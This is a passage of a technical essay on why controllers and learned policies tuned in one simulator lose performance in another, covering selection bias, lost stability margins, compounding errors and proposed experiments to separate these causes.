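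Suppose 1,000 candidates would all score 70 in H, $c$ is zero, and the candidates' scores in L have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of 1,000 such errors is on average 3.24 standard deviations above zero, so the winner scores about 76.5 in L and loses about 6.5 points in H. A rule that its designer fixed before seeing any scores has an average error of zero, so the winner's excess drop is also about 6.5 points.

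The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 3.1 points for ten to 5.0 for a hundred and 9.7 for a million. Successive versions of a policy resemble each other and share errors, so a thousand updates amount to fewer than a thousand independent candidates.

The overstatement is smaller when the candidates differ in quality. Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to* that paper gives the expected disappointment for three options whose estimates have a standard deviation of 1. It is 0.85 if the options are equally good, 0.54 if neighbouring options differ by 1, and 0.07 if they differ by 3. Suppose the true scores in the example with 1,000 candidates also have a standard deviation of 2. The winner then scores about 9.2 points above the average candidate in L, and half of that lead is real. From L to H, the winner loses 4.6 points more than an average rule fixed in advance,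 but it still beats that rule by 4.6 points in H.

Muratore and colleagues prove that this optimisation bias is never negative for a policy chosen on a sample of randomly varied simulators, and that it does not increase, on average, as the sample grows. Their example is a catapult that will launch a person on either Mars or Venus, where the person adjusts the spring to keep the flight low. With 30 random draws of the planet, the best average height in the sample is about 0.9 metres lower than any setting can really achieve. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) explains that the measure only covers transfer to a target from the same distribution as the training variants. If every variant of L omits tyre slip, adding more variants does not reveal the error.

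Errors that L makes every time can have the same effect as the random errors in the example. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (Anand, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained in simulation as an implicit function of the simulator's parameters. Retraining with different simulated friction changes the policy, whereas a fixed rule keeps its thresholds. In the physics-engine experiments, for example, policies exploited errors in a learned model of a two-legged robot.

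If selection causes the excess drop, a controller chosen by search should lose more than the same controller without the search. The ramp study contains nearly this comparison, because its fixed-mode controller is the best of 64 combinations of ramp modes and the ordinary feedback rule is one of the 64. The fixed-mode controller lost 4.62 per cent and the feedback rule lost 4.31 per cent, a difference of 64 vehicles. This is in the predicted direction, but each percentage varies by about 0.2 points between runs, and it is unclear whether the team ran the search in L.

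The size of this difference also shows that the number of candidates cannot explain the much larger loss of end-to-end reinforcement learning. If the 64 combinations were equally good, an overstatement of 64 vehicles would imply errors with a standard deviation of about 27 vehicles. Allowing for differences in quality might double that. End-to-end reinforcement learning had an excess drop of 1,057 vehicles, or about 20 to 40 of these standard deviations, while the expected overstatement for even the best of a million candidates is only 4.9. Therefore, either its errors are larger, perhaps because it can open and close ramps in ways that no combination of modes allows, or the loss has another cause.

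The language models are the strongest evidence for a cause other than overfitting to L. Qwen3-8B, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost between 268 and 339 vehicles more than the feedback rule. They had no training in the traffic simulator, so overfitting cannot explain this unless the researchers revised the written instructions after seeing scores in L, which they do not report doing. Invalid answers do not explain it either. According to He and colleagues, 4.7 per cent of the untrained Qwen model's ramp decisions were invalid, but only 0.4 per cent of Gemini's, and Gemini still lost 5.84 per cent.

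Training in L then reduced Qwen's loss from 6.39 to 3.82 per cent, whereas selection on errors would have increased it. Evidently, training can also teach a policy things that are true in both simulators, and here their effect outweighed that of any errors the policy exploited.

### Running close to limits

An optimiser removes any safety margin that lowers the score in L. Whether this matters in H depends on how the score changes around the best action. If the score has a smooth peak there, misplacing the peak by a small distance $\delta$ lowers the score by an amount roughly proportional to $\delta^2$, so small errors have little effect. If the best action lies at a limit, such as the capacity of a power line, the loss can be proportional to $\delta$, or the whole system can fail.

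This can also happen without learning. In 1978, John Doyle proved that linear–quadratic–Gaussian (LQG) controllers have no guaranteed stability margin. An LQG controller is optimal for a linear system with Gaussian noise and a cost that grows with the square of the deviations. It uses its model to estimate the state from noisy measurements, then multiplies the estimate by fixed gains. If it could measure the whole state exactly, it would tolerate any actuator at least half as strong as the model assumes, but that guarantee disappears when it has to estimate the state.

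Doyle's counterexample has two state variables and one actuator. Let $m$ be the actuator's real strength divided by its strength in the model, $f$ the size of the control gains and $d$ the size of the estimator gains. The system can be stable only if

$$1 + (1-m)\,f d > 0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad m < 1 + \frac{1}{f d}$$

The gains follow from the designer's model:

$$f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}, \qquad d = 2 + \sqrt{4+\sigma}$$

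Here $q$ is the weight on deviations relative to control effort, and $\sigma$ is the strength of the disturbances relative to the measurement noise. If both are 60, both gains are 10, and the system becomes unstable when the actuator is just over 1 per cent stronger than the model assumes. Larger values of $q$ and $\sigma$ can make this margin arbitrarily small. The controller is still exactly optimal for its model, and every number in it comes from a formula. LQG controllers can be robust, but the proof shows that their robustness is not guaranteed.

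If lost margins explain the excess drops, controllers that come closer to the limits should lose more, whether or not they are learned. The power plant results mostly fit this explanation. Before the simulator scaled anything back, the trained language model's commands would have broken a voltage or line limit in 5.2 of the 144 five-minute intervals in an episode, compared with 9.4 for MPC, 11.2 for hierarchical reinforcement learning and 26.8 for end-to-end reinforcement learning. Their cost increases follow the same order. Gemini is the exception, because its commands would have broken a limit in 12.1 intervals, more than hierarchical reinforcement learning, but its cost rose by a smaller percentage.

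This would also mean that policies with better scores in L tend to transfer worse. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) predicts this trade-off and proposes choosing the policy with the best simulated score among those that reach a set level of transferability. In two experiments, however, the policy with the smallest drop also had a high score in L. The trained language model had the second-best score in L on both tasks and the smallest losses. ActivePLR, which chooses unfamiliar weather for training a heating policy, beat ordinary reinforcement learning in L and lost less than half as much. The trade-off is unavoidable only when a policy can't improve its score in L or its transfer without making the other worse, and training often stops well before that point.

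### Unfamiliar states and accumulating errors

A small difference between simulators can grow if the controller does not correct it. Suppose that H moves a room 0.1 °C further from its target at every step than L does, and that the controller cancels a share $k$ of the current deviation $x$:

$$x_{t+1} = (1-k)\,x_t + 0.1$$

A schedule timed in L makes no correction, so $k$ is 0 and the room is 2 °C off target after 20 steps. A feedback rule with $k = 0.5$ corrects the deviation whatever its cause and keeps it at or below 0.2 °C.

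Most learned policies also receive measurements and can respond to them, but training fits their responses to the states they visit in L and does not constrain their responses in other states. If a policy responds slightly in the wrong direction in an unfamiliar state ($k = -0.1$), the deviation reaches 5.7 °C after 20 steps. Each mistake also takes the policy further from the states it trained on. Peng and colleagues describe the same process in learned traffic models, where small prediction errors build up over a simulation until the traffic becomes unrealistic.

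Sometimes a policy receives familiar readings but needs to respond differently. *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lin and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a robot that receives the same readings on snow as on dry ground but moves differently. A policy that receives only the current readings cannot distinguish between the two surfaces.

He and colleagues suggest that the feedback rule and MPC transfer well because they compute each action from current measurements and have little to overfit. Their two reinforcement-learning controllers partly test this. Both used the same learning algorithm and information, but the hierarchical one left the opening and closing of ramps to feedback rules. It lost 5.35 per cent on the road, compared with 10.09 per cent for the end-to-end policy. The hierarchical policy also had fewer ways to exploit errors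 in L, so this result supports the selection explanation as well.

An experiment by Muratore and colleagues is also suggestive. They trained policies to centre a ball on a tilting plate and to balance a pole on a cart. Policies trained on a single version of the simulator solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real equipment they succeeded in only two trials with the ball and none with the pole. Before each ball trial, a simple feedback controller had moved the ball to its starting position on the same plate, to a specified accuracy. We can't calculate an excess drop from this, because the controller's task was different and the paper gives no simulated score for it, but it does show that ordinary feedback could control the ball on the real equipment.

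Jang and colleagues expected ActivePLR to transfer well because training in more varied weather should prepare a policy for more states and limit the build-up of errors. ActivePLR's small drop is consistent with this. But domain randomization also covered a wide range of weather and still lost about 7 per cent, so variety alone was not enough to keep the loss small. Jang and colleagues also speculate that the hourly simulator contains an attractive strategy that does not exist at 15-minute steps, and that both of their methods settled on it. This might explain why the two methods scored about the same in L, but not why ActivePLR lost less in H.

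Feedback does not protect a controller from the effects of late measurements. With $k = 0.5$ in the example, the room temperature still settles when the readings are two steps old, but when they are three steps old, the room swings between too hot and too cold by growing amounts. This is consistent with the traffic-signal experiments, where a 20-second delay hurt the max-pressure rule about as much as the learned policies.

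The untrained language models don't fit the simple version of this explanation, because they set modes for the same feedback gates that the rule uses. They may have misjudged the occupancy readings, which differ between the two simulators. A language model could treat the same congestion as severe in one simulator and mild in the other, without having learned anything from either.

In the driving results, PDM-Closed lost points in nuPlan-R even though it replans at every step. Planners that imitate human drivers mostly gained, probably because the new traffic was closer to their training data. A more realistic simulator can therefore bring a learned policy closer to the states it was trained on.

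### Controllers that hardly respond

A controller may lose little because its actions barely depend on what happens. Let $u$ be the sequence of commands that a policy gives in L, and let $J_H(u)$ be the average score when a researcher replays those commands in H under the same outside conditions. The drop splits into two parts:

$$D(\pi) = \underbrace{J_L(\pi) - J_H(u)}_{\text{same commands, new simulator}} + \underbrace{J_H(u) - J_H(\pi)}_{\text{changed responses}}$$

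The second part is zero for a controller that ignores every reading that differs between the simulators. It is positive if the policy's reactions in H increase the drop and negative if they reduce it. A good feedback rule should have a negative second part, because its corrections recover some of the loss from the original commands. Two controllers can therefore have equally small drops even if one loses little from its original commands and the other loses more but recovers the difference through its corrections.

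The random heating controller lost almost nothing, as expected for a controller that does not respond to its readings. The fixed-time signal rule fits this explanation even better, because no sensor fault could affect it. But ignoring the readings removes only the second part of the drop, and a ban on certain phase changes still made the fixed-time rule far slower at one Tempe intersection. In the driving benchmark, the replayed human driver responded to nothing and gained 17 points. The feedback rule on the ramps checks the traffic every minute, so a weak response cannot explain its small loss either.

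A controller can also lose little because its choices barely affect the outcome. Among the power plant scenarios, He and colleagues identify a group in which it is so hot outside that cooling takes priority almost throughout. In these scenarios, their language model cost only 0.3 per cent less than MPC, and the uncertainty interval included zero. The optimiser had almost no freedom to move the cooling to cheaper hours. Different controllers should lose similar amounts under such conditions, whatever their quality, so including many of these scenarios in a test would make excess drops look smaller.

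### Rules that share a simulator's assumptions

People who write rules also make assumptions, some of which come from a simulator. If a rule depends on something that is true only in L, it should lose performance in H much as an overfitted policy does. If its designer tuned it in H, its drop should be unusually small, because the rule is less well suited to L. The size of the drop would then depend more on where the assumptions came from than on whether a person or an algorithm chose the parameters.

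PDM-Closed fits the first case because it contains the same car-following rule as the simulated traffic. It lost 10.5 per cent on the hard scenes when that traffic changed. The ramp rule resembles the second case because its thresholds came from SUMO and the team converted them for use in L.

Other driving results do not fit this explanation. On the interactive Waymo scenes, PDM-Closed gained more than PPO when SMART's learned traffic replaced the IDM cars, even though PDM-Closed shared a rule with those cars and PPO did not. All four planners gained, so the new traffic was probably easier in those scenes. Sharing an assumption with L makes a rule vulnerable only if H breaks that assumption in situations where the rule depends on it.

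Tuning a rule-based controller in L can create the same dependence, and can hide much of the effect of selection when the controller is compared with a learned policy. In the example with 1,000 candidates, if the rule's designer tried 100 equally good settings in L, the rule's score would be overstated by 5.0 points. The learned policy's excess drop would then be 1.5 points instead of 6.5, although its own score in L would be overstated by as much as before. The 5.0 points is an upper estimate, because settings that differ only in two or three thresholds behave alike and share most of their errors.

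### Experiments that would separate the causes

The existing comparisons change too many things at once. A learned policy usually differs from its baseline in the amount of search, the readings it uses, the actions it can take and how close its plans come to the limits. Three further experiments could separate the effects of these differences using the same simulators.

One test is to tune the rule with the same search budget as the learned policy. For the ramps, researchers could draw random sets of 10, 100 and 1,000 combinations of modes from the 65,536 available, pick the best in each set using L, and measure each winner's drop on fresh scenarios. If selection is important, the drop should grow with the size of the set, as it does in the worked example. If the drop hardly changes while a learned policy with the same budget loses far more, the number of candidates is not the main cause.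 Testing one combination on 50 scenarios takes 3,000 simulated decision intervals, so testing 1,000 combinations would take three million and testing all of them would take about 200 million. The researchers could repeat the search in H to find out how much the rule's drop depends on where they tuned it.

A second experiment would measure the drop throughout training by saving the policy at regular intervals and running each saved version in both simulators. Suppose its scores in L and H rise from 60 and 54 to 80 and 72, and then its score in L rises to 90 while its score in H stays at 72. Early training improved the policy in both simulators, but the last ten points of improvement appear only in L. Recording how close line loads, queues or other quantities are to their limits at each stage would help to distinguish lost margins from other errors. If the drop grows only as the margins shrink,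 operating near the limits is the more likely cause. If the drop is already large in the first competent version and then stays constant, unfamiliar readings or a harder H would be more plausible causes.

*Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) points out that scores keep oscillating after training appears to have levelled off, so picking the best late version of a policy in L adds another round of selection. The paper instead estimates each policy's worst-case score over conditions within a set distance of the simulator's. This estimate predicted real performance better than the simulator's score did. To measure the drop itself, researchers should fix the stopping point in advance and report results for every saved version.

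The third experiment is to train a reference policy in H, so that researchers can separate the effect of training in L from the effect of a lower attainable score in H. According to Anand and colleagues, training in L instead of H does not lower a policy's score in H if the best action in every state is the same in both environments. Even then, scores in L can be poor predictors of scores in H. In that case the transferred policy would have a large drop, but the reference policy would not beat it in H.

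The reference policy should start from the transferred policy's parameters, so that slow training in H does not leave it further behind the transferred policy. Muratore and colleagues use this approach to compare policies trained on different random versions of one simulator, giving both policies the same starting conditions and sensor noise. When a reference policy does worse than the policy under test, they look for a better reference and, if they find none, set the difference to zero. An experiment on the causes of the drop should keep the negative differences, because averaging only positive values and zeros would overstate the performance lost by training in L.

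Researchers should also run the reference policy in L. If it loses performance there too, each policy depends on the simulator it was trained in, as the walking policies did when they were moved between physics engines in both directions. If both policies score higher in L than in H, H is probably the harder simulator.
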